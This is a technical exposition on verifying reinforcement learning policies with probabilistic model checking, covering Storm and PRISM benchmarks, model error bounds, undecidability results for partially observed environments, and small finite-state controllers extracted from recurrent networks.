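| Environment | Full MDP: states | Full MDP: transitions | Chain: states | Chain: transitions | Building | Solving |
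|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart grid | 271 | 10,144 | 40 | 176 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 39,608 | 252 | 507 | 5 | 0 |
| Stock market | 14,760 | 89,506 | 130 | 377 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Crazy Climber | 57,344 | 499,712 | 8,193 | 32,772 | 175 | 0 |
| James Bond | 172,032 | 3,182,592 | 159,744 | 1,105,920 | 1,997 | 0.3 |
| Collision, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 118,595,768 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 | 3,106 | 226 |
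| Collision, 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 211,956,692 | 1,771,561 | 52,433,826 | 3,909 | 314 |
| Collision, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 359,797,152 | 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 | 6,619 | failed |

In the collision task, an agent must avoid two moving obstacles on a grid. For the 10 × 10 grid, Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP but solved the induced chain. It also solved the chain for the 11 × 11 grid, but could not solve the one COOL-MC built for the 12 × 12 grid. The largest chain that Storm solved in any of these studies thus has about 1.8 million states.

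A large workstation could probably handle a chain of 100 million states, although none of these studies tried one. Building the two larger collision chains took about 2.2 milliseconds per state. At this speed, a chain of 100 million states would take two and a half days to build, though running the network on many states at once would shorten that time. With 30 transitions per state and sixteen bytes per transition, the chain would occupy 48 GB. It would have only about 56 times as many states as a chain of 1.8 million, which corresponds to fewer than six additional yes/no variables.

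Small chains can be checked repeatedly. In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) examined which parts of a taxi policy's network matter for which task. They used model checking to find the relevant states, 12 for completing one job and 206 for completing two, and recorded which units of the network were active together in those states. The passenger's destination and the number of completed jobs ranked as the most important inputs for the second task. When they disconnected these inputs and checked the policy again, the probability of completing two jobs fell from 1 to 0.25.

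### Policies that act at random

The reduction in states depends on the policy choosing a single action in each state. Many training algorithms produce a network that outputs a probability for every action, and the usual formula for these probabilities never gives exactly 0. Every action is then possible, so every state of the full MDP is reachable.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* measures the effect. It compares the chain for the network's most probable action with the chain for the actual, random policy and with the full MDP:

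| Environment | Most probable action only | Random policy | Full MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 123 states, 2.5 s | 496 states, 11 s | 496 states, 0.06 s |
| Crazy Climber | 8,192 states, 146 s | 40,960 states, 1,313 s | 40,960 states, 0.4 s |
| Avoidance | 625 states, 1.5 s | 15,625 states, 1,325 s | 15,625 states, 2 s |

For the random policy, the chain has as many states as the full MDP but takes hundreds of times longer to build, because building the full MDP requires no queries to a network. The chain is still needed to evaluate a particular policy. In Freeway, the trained policy gets the chicken across the road with probability 0.7, while the full MDP gives only the best achievable probability, which is 1.

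Replacing a stochastic policy with one that always takes the most probable action can change the verification result completely. In Crazy Climber, a game about climbing a wall while objects fall, the simplified policy never collides, while the stochastic policy is certain to collide. The platelet and bridge studies use a training algorithm that normally produces stochastic policies, but they verify a version that always takes one fixed action per state. Their results apply to a deployed system only if it also takes that fixed action in each state.

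### Randomness in the environment

A policy that always takes the same action in a given state may still reach almost every state if the environment is random enough. The chain for the 10 × 10 collision grid has exactly 100³ states, one for every way to place the agent and the two obstacles on 100 cells. The agent cannot keep the obstacles out of any cell, so their positions multiply the number of states under any policy. Fixing the policy removes only 7% of the states here. It removes three quarters of the transitions, because the chain keeps only one of the agent's four actions in each state.

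Restricting the sepsis model to the trained policy does not reduce its 717 states. Under that policy, a state has 49 possible successors on average, and all 717 states can be reached in a few steps.

More generally, objects that move randomly and independently of the agent can bring back the full state explosion under every policy. Platelet ordering avoids this because the policy largely controls the stock, and a sensible policy keeps the stock within a narrow range.

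### Continuous variables

If a state contains real numbers such as positions or temperatures, the list in the construction may never become empty. Even if each action has two possible outcomes, the number of states can double with every step and exceed a million after 20 steps, because two different histories almost never lead to exactly the same real numbers. If the outcome varies continuously, a single step has infinitely many possible successors.

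The usual solution is to group similar values. The sepsis model sorts patients into 716 clusters based on 47 measurements, and the network receives the average measurements of the patient's cluster. Verification therefore covers the network's decisions at only those 716 points. Hardly any real patient matches an average exactly, and the network may choose a different treatment for a patient whose values differ slightly from it. Ruling this out requires verifying the network on those other values too, which is computationally hard.

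COOL-MC is also limited to memoryless policies, so Gross suggests adding the relevant parts of the patient's history to the state, though this increases the number of states and transitions.

### The model has to be right

These probabilities are exact for the PRISM description of the environment. They hold for the real system only if the description includes everything that can happen, with the correct probabilities.

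The case studies fall well short of this. The sepsis probabilities come from treatments between 2001 and 2012, and Gross repeats the creators' warning against using the benchmark to guide medical practice. The platelet model uses demand figures from a single Dutch blood bank and assumes demand never exceeds 20 units a day. In the bridge model, bridges deteriorate independently and inspectors always know the exact condition of each one. Only some of the deterioration rates come from an earlier engineering study.

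The property can also differ from what its name suggests. In the platelet model, the stock counts as empty if no units are left after the next delivery has arrived. If the bank has 5 units, demand is 8 and 10 units arrive the next morning, 3 units of demand go unmet, but the stock does not count as empty. The 2.9% figure is therefore not the probability of a shortage.

Errors in a model's transition probabilities cause a bounded error in the probabilities computed from it. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the model's distribution over next states is within distance ε of the true one in every state, then the probability of any event within H steps differs by at most H · ε between the model and the real system. This holds because the two can be run side by side, with random outcomes paired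 so that they agree as often as possible. In each step they separate with probability at most ε, so they separate within H steps with probability at most H · ε.

Over 100 days, an error of 0.0001 per day can change a result by at most one percentage point. If the error is 0.01 per day, the bound is 100 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. The actual change may be much smaller, but showing that requires knowing more about the system.

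### Distilling a policy into a small model

The same argument can help when there is no description of the environment or its variables are continuous. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez developed a method that learns a small model together with a simplified policy. An encoder φ maps every real state s to one of finitely many latent states. A latent model gives the probability P̄(z, a, z′) of moving from latent state z to z′ under action a, and a latent policy σ̄ chooses an action in each latent state. Because the latent model is finite, Storm can check it under the latent policy.

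The guarantee applies to the real environment under the distilled policy, which encodes the state s as φ(s) and takes the action σ̄(φ(s)). It does not apply to the original network, which may act differently in some states, so anyone relying on the guarantee has to deploy the distilled policy.

A basic version of the error bound follows from the side-by-side argument. Let e(s) be the total variation distance between the true distribution of the next latent state, φ(s′), and the latent model's prediction. Assume that the encoder never puts a target state and a non-target state in the same group. Then the probabilities of reaching the target within H steps satisfy

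|p_real − p_latent| ≤ E[e(s_0)] + E[e(s_1)] + … + E[e(s_{H−1})] = H · ē,

where s_0, s_1, … are the states that the distilled policy visits in the real environment and ē is the average error along the way. A large error in a state that the policy hardly ever visits therefore does little harm. If each run ends with probability 1 − γ after every step instead of stopping after H steps, the average number of steps 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of H. With neither a step limit nor such a discount, the bound becomes useless.

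Samples of real behaviour are enough to bound ē. Run the distilled policy up to a randomly chosen step, observe the next latent state z′, and record 1 − P̄(z, a, z′), the probability that the model gave to all other outcomes. The expected value of this number is never smaller than ē. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, n independent runs give an upper bound that is valid with probability 1 − δ and at most η above the recorded average if

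n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2η²).

This formula doesn't depend on the number of states or the size of the network. For 95% confidence and η = 0.01, about 15,000 runs are enough. But the bound multiplies η by H, so keeping its contribution within 0.01 over 100 steps requires η = 0.0001, which takes about 150 million runs. Simulating the distilled policy directly would estimate a single probability to within 0.01 with about 18,000 runs. The latent model is worth the extra effort mainly for checking many properties or searching for a better policy.

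This estimate can also be far too pessimistic. If the next state depends on a fair coin flip, even a perfect latent model gives each outcome probability 1/2, so the recorded number is always 1/2 although the true error is 0. The bound is then useless after two steps. The estimate works best in nearly deterministic environments.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, acknowledges that current error estimates are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment, assumptions that no longer hold once the policy changes. In his example, a delivery robot trained mainly in the central corridor of a warehouse discovers a shortcut. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts that never appeared in the data drive through it.

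## Which questions about partially observed environments have no algorithm?

In all the environments checked so far, the policy sees the complete state, but most real agents don't. A delivery robot infers its position from imprecise sensors, and a doctor infers a disease from symptoms. When the agent receives only observations, some problems that linear programming solves quickly for an MDP have no algorithm, even with unlimited time and memory.

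### Beliefs

In the Tiger problem, a standard toy example, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent wants to open the other one. The agent can open a door or listen first. Suppose listening indicates the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.8 and incorrectly with probability 0.2. The game ends when the agent opens a door.

The agent never sees whether the tiger is on the left or the right, but it can keep track of how likely each possibility is. This probability distribution over hidden states is its belief. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, give the rule for updating a belief b after an action a and an observation o:

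b′(s′) = Σ_s b(s) · T(o, s′ | s, a) / P(o | b, a).

Here T(o, s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ and receiving o when the agent takes action a. The denominator is the total probability of receiving o, which makes the new beliefs sum to 1. In this version the observation comes with the move and need not be a function of the new state. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) note in *Revelations* that one can translate each format into the other in polynomial time.

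Suppose the agent starts with belief 1/2 for each side and hears the tiger on the left. The numerator is 1/2 · 0.8 = 0.4 for "left" and 1/2 · 0.2 = 0.1 for "right", so the new belief in "left" is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the agent hears the tiger on the left again, the belief becomes 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 16/17, or about 0.94. A report from the right would take it back to 0.8. In general, if the agent has heard "left" k times more often than "right", its belief in "left" is

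4^k / (4^k + 1).

This number is different for every k, so even two hidden states can produce infinitely many beliefs. Infinitely many beliefs can also arise without informative observations. If a machine breaks down unnoticed with probability 0.1 in each step, the believed probability that it still works after n steps is 0.9^n.

The belief contains everything in the history that matters for the future. One can therefore treat beliefs as the states of a new, fully observable MDP, called the belief MDP. If V(b) is the highest probability of reaching the target from belief b, and b_{a,o} is the updated belief, then before the target is reached

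V(b) = max_a Σ_o P(o | b, a) · V(b_{a,o}).

This equation has the same form as the one for an ordinary MDP. But a linear program built from it would have one unknown for each belief, and there may be infinitely many beliefs.

### A domino puzzle as an environment

No algorithm can decide, for every partially observed environment, whether some policy reaches the target with probability above a given threshold. Fijalkow and colleagues credit the proof to Madani, Hanks and Condon. The proof was needed because an infinite belief MDP does not by itself rule out an algorithm.

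The proof uses probabilistic finite automata, which read a word one letter at a time and move at random between finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on the letter. An automaton accepts a word if it is in an accepting state after reading the last letter. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can decide whether a given automaton accepts some word with probability above a given threshold.

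An automaton becomes a POMDP as follows.

1. The letters become actions.
2. There is only one observation, so the agent learns nothing along the way. A policy without random choices is then a fixed sequence of actions, which is a word. Random choices only mix several words, and an average cannot exceed the best of its parts.
3. An extra action, "stop", leads from the accepting states to the target and from all other states to a dead end.

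Some policy reaches the target with probability above the threshold if and only if the automaton accepts some word with probability above the threshold. An algorithm for POMDPs would therefore also decide whether such a word exists.

We can see why the question about words is undecidable from Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle for which no algorithm exists. Each domino has one string on its upper half and another on its lower half, and there are unlimited copies of each domino. The puzzle is to decide whether some row of dominoes reads the same along the upper and lower halves. For example, if domino A has 1 above 12 and domino B has 21 above 1, the row AB reads 121 on both halves.

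We can turn the puzzle into an automaton by treating each string as the digits after the point in a base-3 number. The string 121 becomes 1/3 + 2/9 + 1/27 = 16/27. Because the digit 0 never occurs, different strings always give different numbers.

An automaton with three states (accepted, rejected and undecided) can accept a row with exactly this probability. For the upper strings, reading A in the undecided state leads to each of the three states with probability 1/3. Reading B in the undecided state leads to the accepted state with probability 7/9, since 0.21 in base 3 is 2/3 + 1/9, and to each of the other two with probability 1/9. After AB, the probability of acceptance is 1/3 + 1/3 · 7/9 = 16/27, as required.

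Now let U be the number for the upper row and V the number for the lower row. A fair coin at the start decides whether the automaton follows the upper strings and accepts with probability U, or follows the lower strings and accepts with probability 1 − V. The overall probability is

p = 1/2 · U + 1/2 · (1 − V),

which equals 1/2 exactly when the two rows match. Finally, run two independent copies and accept if the first copy accepts and the second doesn't. The probability of this is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4 and reaches 1/4 only at p = 1/2. For A alone, U is 1/3 and V is 5/9, so p is 7/18 and p(1 − p) is about 0.238. For AB it is exactly 1/4.

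Finding a non-empty word with probability 1/4 therefore means solving the puzzle. Adding a small bonus that shrinks with the length of the word changes the question from whether a word's probability equals the maximum to whether it exceeds a threshold.

The problem is undecidable because a solution can be arbitrarily long, and there is no way to tell when to stop looking for one. State explosion is not the cause, since this construction has about 40 states no matter how many dominoes there are.

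One half of the problem does have a procedure. A program can try all plans of length 1, then all plans of length 2, and so on. If any policy exceeds the threshold, then so does some policy that stops after finitely many steps, and the search will eventually find it. What no program can always do is confirm that no such policy exists. Unfortunately, that is the half needed for safety, where the claim to prove is that no policy reaches the bad states with probability above the threshold. (If the policy is already fixed, there is nothing to search for, and the argument does not apply.)

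### Approximation fails as well

In the domino construction, rows that don't match can come extremely close to 1/4, and such a small difference may not matter in practice. But a 1989 result by Condon and Lipton rules out even rough estimates. Fijalkow and colleagues explain that it implies no algorithm can distinguish POMDPs whose highest reachability probability is above 2/3 from those where it is below 1/3. An estimate with an error of less than 1/6 would distinguish them, so no algorithm can guarantee one.

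An environment can create such a large gap by checking the record of a computation. The agent's actions repeatedly spell out a supposed record of a program running until it halts. The environment tests the record at random, and the agent reaches the target if the record passes. If the program halts, the agent can give the true record and succeed with high probability. If the program never halts, every such record contains an error, which the tests will probably catch.

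The environment has finite memory, but the record may contain numbers of any size. Coin tosses can compare two such numbers, m and n, without storing them. Consider two events:

- A fair coin selects m or n. The environment then tosses two coins for each unit of the selected number, and they all come up heads. The probability is 1/2 · (4^−m + 4^−n).
- The environment tosses one coin for each unit of both numbers, and they all come up heads. The probability is 2^−(m+n).

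If m = n, the two events are equally likely. If m and n differ by 1, the first event is 25% more likely than the second, and this advantage grows with the difference. Tossing more coins per unit makes the advantage as large as desired. Both events are rare, so the agent has to repeat its record many times.

The policy in this proof outputs a text to an environment designed to check it, which is very different from what a robot controller does. For numbers in the hundreds, it would have to run for longer than the age of the universe. Limiting the number of steps makes the problem decidable.

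### What is decidable for which objective

The table summarises the all-policies question for POMDPs with listed states. A discounted reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, for some γ below 1, so later rewards count for less.

| Quantity or question | General POMDPs |
|---|---|
| Highest total reward in a limited number of steps | Computable; comparing it with a threshold is PSPACE-complete |
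| Highest discounted reward | Approximable to any precision; comparison with an exact threshold undecidable |
| Can a policy reach the target with probability 1? | Decidable, EXPTIME-complete |
| Can policies get arbitrarily close to probability 1? | Undecidable |
| Highest probability of reaching the target | Not even approximable |
| Highest probability of never entering bad states | Approximable to any precision; comparison with an exact threshold undecidable |
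| Highest long-run average reward | Not even approximable |

The PSPACE result assumes that the number of steps is no larger than the description of the POMDP. Discounting has almost the same effect as a limit on steps. With γ = 0.95, rewards after step 200 contribute at most 0.0035% of the largest possible total, so a program can ignore them. The guarantees of popular POMDP planning algorithms rely on discounting, and Fijalkow and colleagues point out that these guarantees do not extend to ordinary reachability.

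*Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) provides the results for probability 1 and distinguishes reaching a target with certainty from getting arbitrarily close to certainty. In the Tiger problem, for example, an agent that listens until one side is k reports ahead and then opens the other door succeeds with probability 4^k/(4^k + 1), which is 0.985 for k = 3 and more than 0.999999 for k = 10. Increasing k brings this probability as close to 1 as desired, but no policy succeeds with probability exactly 1, because some doubt always remains when the agent opens a door.

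Certainty is easier to decide because it depends only on which states are possible, not on their exact probabilities. The set of possible states is called the support of the belief. An environment with n states has at most 2^n − 1 supports, so a program can analyse a finite MDP whose states are supports. In the Tiger problem, listening never changes the support because the tiger could still be on either side, so the program can immediately determine that certain success is impossible.

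Some properties cannot be determined from supports alone. Belly and colleagues describe an environment much like the machine that breaks down unnoticed. Its support soon consists of "working" and "broken" and then never changes, although the machine is certain to break eventually. The support does not show whether the machine will someday leave the broken state for good. In general, no algorithm can decide whether a policy can ensure with probability 1 that the system visits certain states only finitely often.

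### Avoiding is easier than reaching

For a single policy, safety and reachability are equally hard to compute. This is no longer true when we look for the best or worst policy, because the highest probability of staying safe corresponds to the lowest probability of reaching a bad state, not the highest.

A guarantee for an agent that might do anything requires an upper bound on the highest probability of reaching a bad state. No algorithm can approximate this probability in general. For building a safe agent, the relevant quantity is the highest achievable probability of avoiding bad states, which an algorithm can approximate for every POMDP. Fijalkow and colleagues attribute the second result to a 2025 paper by Bertrand, Bouyer, Brihaye, Fournier and Vandenhove on countable MDPs.

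The difference arises because an agent trying to stay safe accumulates risk over time. At any point, part of the agent's belief may be secure, meaning that a single plan never fails from any state in that part. Whatever plan the agent follows, the states that are not secure under it can lead to a bad state within N = 2^n steps, where n is the number of states. If every possible transition has probability at least p, then at least a fraction p^N of the insecure part reaches a bad state in every N steps. These losses cannot add up to more than 1, so within 1/(ε · p^N) rounds of N steps, the expected insecure part must be at most ε in some round. A program can therefore compute in advance how far to search to achieve a safety probability within ε of the best.

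The number of rounds can be computed in advance, but it can be too large to be practical. For ten states and p = 0.1, N is 1,024 and the number of rounds has more than a thousand digits.

An agent trying to reach a target may lose nothing by waiting, so it can gather information for a million steps before acting. Searching longer and longer plans gives better lower bounds on the highest probability of reaching the target, but nothing shows how much an even longer plan could add.

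*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) proves that maximising a suitable discounted reward becomes equivalent to maximising the probability of staying safe as γ approaches 1. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 − γ for every safe step. A run that stays safe forever has a total discounted reward of 1, and a run that fails after T steps has a total of 1 − γ^T. With γ = 0.99, an agent that always fails after 1,000 steps still gets 0.99996. For a fixed γ, late failures therefore barely reduce the total. Bork, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs*, consider discounting inadequate for some safety analyses for this reason.

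The highest probability of avoiding a set of states can be approximated, and subtracting it from 1 gives the lowest probability with which any policy reaches them. An algorithm can therefore estimate the minimum probability that an arbitrary agent will trigger an alarm, but no algorithm can estimate the maximum probability that it will cause damage.

### Environments that reveal their state

Researchers have looked for classes of POMDPs in which these problems are decidable. In a revealing POMDP, the agent has some chance of learning the exact state after every step. More precisely, whenever an action can move the environment from s to s′, that move can produce an observation that never follows the same action when the new state is not s′. Belly and colleagues also study a weaker condition, under which the agent is certain of the state infinitely often, whatever policy it follows.

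A device that sends its exact state over an unreliable connection satisfies the definition, for example when only nine out of ten messages arrive. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) models sensors of this kind, which report either the exact value or nothing. For the weaker condition, Belly and colleagues give the example of a system that occasionally resets and lets the agent observe the reset.

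The Tiger problem is not revealing. The agent receives every report, but any of them may be wrong, so it is never certain where the tiger is until it opens a door. Many real sensors also produce readings that always arrive but may be wrong.

Revelations help because they keep uncertainty from accumulating indefinitely. In the example of the unreliable connection, the probability of ten lost messages in a row is 10^−10. Whenever a message arrives, the agent starts again from one of finitely many known states. Both undecidability proofs above, by contrast, require the agent to act for an unlimited time without learning the state.

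Asadi and colleagues showed that the highest probability of reaching a target in a revealing POMDP can be approximated in exponential time. Their result covers parity objectives, a general class that includes reachability, safety and properties such as "every request eventually gets an answer". In a September 2026 paper, Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie proved that approximating long-run average rewards in revealing POMDPs is EXPTIME-complete.

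To get an upper bound on the running time, Asadi and colleagues turn the problem of finding the highest long-run average into a reachability problem. They first calculate the average that the agent can secure from each state by staying within a region it never has to leave. Then, whenever the agent learns its state, they also let it commit to staying, which ends the process and leads to a target with probability equal to that average. The highest probability of reaching this target equals the highest long-run average in the original problem.

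The proof of hardness starts from a different question, whether a policy in an ordinary POMDP can stay safe with probability 1. It then modifies the environment so that each step has some chance of revealing the state and some chance of a visible restart. The agent receives 1 for each safe step and nothing once it has failed. If certain safety is possible, the average reward is 1. If not, every restart gives the agent another chance to fail, so it is certain to fail eventually and the average is 0. Any estimate with an error below 1/2 would distinguish the two cases, so a rough estimate is as hard to compute as a precise one.

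Belly and colleagues tested a simple implementation of their algorithm on a revealing version of the Tiger problem. It performed better than three standard deep reinforcement learning methods, although these had only 10,000 training steps. The researchers suspect that revelations are common in practice but leave investigating this to future work.

### Environments in which knowledge is never lost

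Fijalkow and colleagues propose another restriction, to posterior-deterministic POMDPs, in which the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. The agent may not know the state at the beginning, but once it does, it can track the state from then on. More generally, the number of states it considers possible never increases.

The Tiger problem belongs to this class, since the tiger does not move. A more realistic example is treating a patient who belongs to one of several types that respond differently to drugs. The doctor sees the symptoms but not the type, which never changes. Such problems also come up in conservation biology, where managers have to act without knowing which model of an ecosystem is correct.

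The machine that breaks down unnoticed does not fit, because even if its condition is known today, tomorrow's observation does not show whether it has broken since. Delayed observations usually do not fit either, because they give information about an earlier state. However, delays can be handled more simply. For example, if a robot learns its position one step late, its last known position and its last action can serve as the state of an ordinary MDP.

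| System | Revealing? | Posterior-deterministic? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly changing device, exact status messages that may get lost | yes | no |
| Patient of an unknown, unchanging type | no | yes |
| Robot that moves at random and learns its position one step late | no | no (but reducible to an MDP) |
| Machine that breaks down unnoticed, with an imprecise gauge | no | no |

For posterior-deterministic POMDPs, Fijalkow and colleagues can approximate the highest reachability probability to any precision. Their algorithm explores a tree of beliefs and maintains a lower and an upper bound on this probability. A simpler version that treated every unexplored branch as a possible success might never improve its upper bound. Suppose listening in the Tiger problem is useless because each report is correct only half the time. The highest probability of success is then 1/2. But the agent can always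 listen once more before deciding, so there is an unexplored branch at every depth and the upper bound remains 1.

The full algorithm detects when the agent can remain within the same group of supports forever. If the observations depend on the hidden state, the agent can learn that state with any desired reliability by waiting. The algorithm therefore calculates the value separately for each hidden state and takes the weighted average, which is 1 for the normal Tiger problem. If the observations are uninformative, waiting doesn't help, so the algorithm considers only the actions that end the wait. This gives 1/2 when the reports are useless. If the observations distinguish some hidden states but not others, the algorithm splits the belief into groups of states that the agent cannot tell apart.

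The time this takes may be triply exponential, meaning 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 to the power of a polynomial. Even if the polynomial equals only 3, that is about 10^77. Fijalkow and colleagues do not know whether a faster algorithm exists. Their result shows that the problem is solvable in principle for this class, but it does not yet provide a tool.

### How Storm and PRISM bound the probabilities

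Undecidability only rules out an algorithm that always succeeds. A program can still compute correct upper and lower bounds for every POMDP, and these are often tight enough to prove a particular claim.

The easiest way to get an upper bound is to assume that the agent sees the full state. A policy with more information can do at least as well, so the highest probability in the fully observable MDP is never below the true maximum. But this bound can be very weak. Bork and colleagues mention the game Mastermind, which is trivial for a player who can see the secret code. In their nine-state example, a policy that sees the state reaches its goal with probability 1. The best memoryless policy that relies on observations reaches it with probability 0.58, and a policy that behaves differently in its first step reaches it with probability 0.64. The true maximum for policies that rely on observations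 is between 0.65 and 0.7.

A better method replaces the infinite set of beliefs with a finite grid. At resolution η, the grid contains only beliefs whose probabilities are multiples of 1/η. Whenever the agent reaches a belief between grid points, the method replaces it with a random choice among neighbouring points, weighted so that their average is the original belief.

Suppose the Tiger agent may listen only once. Its belief in one side is then 0.8, which is also its highest probability of success. At resolution 1, the grid contains only the two certain beliefs. The lottery replaces the agent's belief with one of these, so the estimated probability of success is 1. At resolution 2, the grid also includes the belief 1/2. The lottery gives certainty with probability 0.6 and the belief 1/2 with probability 0.4, so the estimate is 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 1/2 = 0.8, which is correct. Every lottery in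 effect gives the agent extra information, which can only help it, so the estimate is never too low.

The number of grid points can also explode. For k states that look the same, it equals the number of ways to distribute η units among them. In a benchmark called Grid-avoid, the agent has to reach one cell of a small grid and avoid another without seeing its position. The benchmark has 17 states, 14 of which look the same. These 14 states give 2,380 grid points at resolution η = 4 and 5,200,300 at η = 12.

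Storm, the model checker behind COOL-MC, reduces the work by generating only the grid points it needs and choosing a separate resolution for each observation. It can also stop exploring at a belief and use the value from the fully observable MDP, which keeps the upper bound valid. Evaluating any policy that the agent could follow gives a lower bound. Storm explores the true beliefs up to some point and continues from there with a simple policy. PRISM, another model checker, evaluates the policy from its grid.

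Bork and colleagues tested Storm on a processor with 32 GB of memory. The problems below have infinitely many reachable beliefs, and the question is how likely the best policy is to reach its target. In Refuel, a vehicle with limited energy moves without seeing its own position. In Drone, the agent avoids a moving obstacle that it sees only from nearby. Storm computed every lower bound on the probability of reaching the target in at most a minute.

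| Problem | States | Observations | Maximum if the state were visible | Lower bound | Upper bound | Time for upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-avoid | 17 | 4 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.94 | within 1 minute |
| Refuel | 208 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.67 | within 1 minute |
| Refuel | 470 | 66 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.58 | within 30 minutes |
| Refuel | 892 | 84 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 48 seconds |
| Drone | 1,226 | 384 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 7 seconds |
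| Drone | 1,226 | 761 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | within 1 minute |
| Drone | 2,557 | 580 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 57 seconds |

PRISM did much worse. For Grid-avoid, it returned an almost useless interval from 0.21 to 1 after two seconds at resolution 4, and ran out of memory at resolution 12. It ran out of time or memory on all the Refuel and Drone problems. Bork and colleagues attribute most of the difference to Storm generating grid points only when needed, and to better engineering.

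These bounds are useful for some claims but not others. For the largest Refuel problem, they prove that no policy succeeds with probability 0.9 but leave open whether one succeeds with probability 0.5. More computing time does not necessarily help. On the Refuel problem with 470 states, Storm ran out of memory before the 30 minutes were over, and Fijalkow and colleagues note that in general neither tool's bounds are guaranteed to converge.

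Andriushchenko and colleagues report similar limits from the 2023 QComp competition. PRISM failed at resolutions above 11 on a grid problem of side length 4, and Storm ran out of memory above resolution 5 on a Refuel problem of side length 10. Each tool had an hour and 32 GB of memory. The researchers used default settings and caution that adjusting them usually gives better results.

Some POMDPs have only finitely many reachable beliefs, and for these the all-policies question is decidable. Bork and colleagues found that every problem in an earlier PRISM benchmark set is of this kind. In one of them, with about 70,000 states, the task is to compute how likely an adversary is to guess a secret. Storm found the exact answer, 0.2, in 8.5 seconds by building the complete belief MDP, which had about 20,000 beliefs. The grid method gave only an upper bound of 0.84, and the answer would be 1 if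 the adversary could see the state. Storm took ten minutes on a computer network model with about 20,000 states, because its complete belief MDP had about 30 million beliefs. It did not finish within an hour on a larger version with 200,000 states.

Bork and colleagues find that size predicts difficulty even less well for POMDPs than for fully observable MDPs. Storm found the exact answer to a problem where a robot collects rocks of unknown value, which has 6,553 states and infinitely many beliefs, but not to the Refuel problem, which has 470 states. Even so, the POMDPs with infinitely many beliefs in these experiments are far smaller than the 1.8-million-state Markov chain that Storm solved for a fixed policy.

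## Does undecidability apply once the agent's policy is fixed?

The undecidability proofs depend on a search through plans of every length. Fixing the policy removes this search, and if the policy has finitely many memory values, solving a system of linear equations gives the exact probability of reaching the target. The agent's limited view does not prevent this calculation, because the verifier works from the description of the environment and can track the states hidden from the agent.

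### The product of states and memory values

A finite-state controller has a finite set of memory values, a starting value and two rules. In memory value m and with observation o, the first rule gives the probability σ(a | m, o) of each action a. The second gives the probability η(m′ | m, o) of each next memory value m′. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the induced Markov chain on pairs of an environment state and a memory value:

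P_σ((s, m), (s′, m′)) = η(m′ | m, obs(s)) · Σ_a σ(a | m, obs(s)) · P(s, a, s′).

If the next memory value also depends on the action, η moves inside the sum. An environment with 100 states and a controller with 8 memory values give a chain with at most 800 states. Solving 800 linear equations by elimination takes fewer than 200 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

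For a smaller example, take an agent in the Tiger problem that listens until one side is two reports ahead and then opens the other door. Its memory holds the current lead, which is −1, 0 or 1 until it acts, so there are six pairs of tiger position and memory value. By symmetry, three unknowns are enough. Let x(d) be the probability that the agent eventually opens the correct door when the tiger's true side is d reports ahead. Each report is correct with probability 0.8, so

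x(1) = 0.8 + 0.2 · x(0)
x(0) = 0.8 · x(1) + 0.2 · x(−1)
x(−1) = 0.8 · x(0).

The solution is x(0) = 16/17, or about 0.94. The calculation never uses a belief.

The construction works for every POMDP with listed states, including those that encode domino puzzles. The probability of success is easy to compute for any given row of dominoes, but it is undecidable whether a successful row exists.

### From undecidable to very large

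Agents that need memory often use a recurrent neural network. Such a network has a hidden state, a list of numbers that it carries from step to step and updates after each observation. A hidden state of 64 numbers with 16 bits each has 1,024 bits, so it can take up to 2^1024 values, or about 1.8 × 10^308.

An agent with 1,024 bits of memory is still a finite-state controller, so every reachability question about it is decidable. But the resulting Markov chain is too large to write down, because the memory bits act like 1,024 additional yes/no variables in a factored description. The obstacle is now state explosion rather than undecidability.

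The agent will use only some of these memory values. With two possible observations per step, there are about two million histories of up to 20 steps, and the hidden state can take at most one value for each. For up to 100 steps, there are about 2.5 × 10^30 histories. Exploring only the reachable states would keep the chain small if many histories led to exactly the same hidden state, but ordinary training does not encourage hidden states to match in all 1,024 bits. Hudák and colleagues consider computing the exact value of a recurrent policy intractable in general, and they estimate it from 512 simulated runs.

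### Extracting a small controller

One way around this is to replace the network with a small controller that behaves similarly, and verify that instead. In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) insert a bottleneck of B units that each round their value to −1, 0 or 1, so the memory can take at most 3^B values. They run the modified network in the environment, record which memory value follows which, and turn the record into a table that serves as the controller. PRISM then analyses the product of this controller and the environment.

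If the controller fails the requirement, the program checks the controller's decisions in the pairs of state and memory value that are critical for the failure. Nearly random choices suggest the network needs more training data. If the choices are definite but wrong, the program gives the controller more memory. In a five-state example, three states look the same to the agent, which has to reach a target with probability at least 0.9. With a single memory value, a controller that always goes up succeeds with probability 1/3. Two memory values let it alternate between up and down, which meets the requirement.

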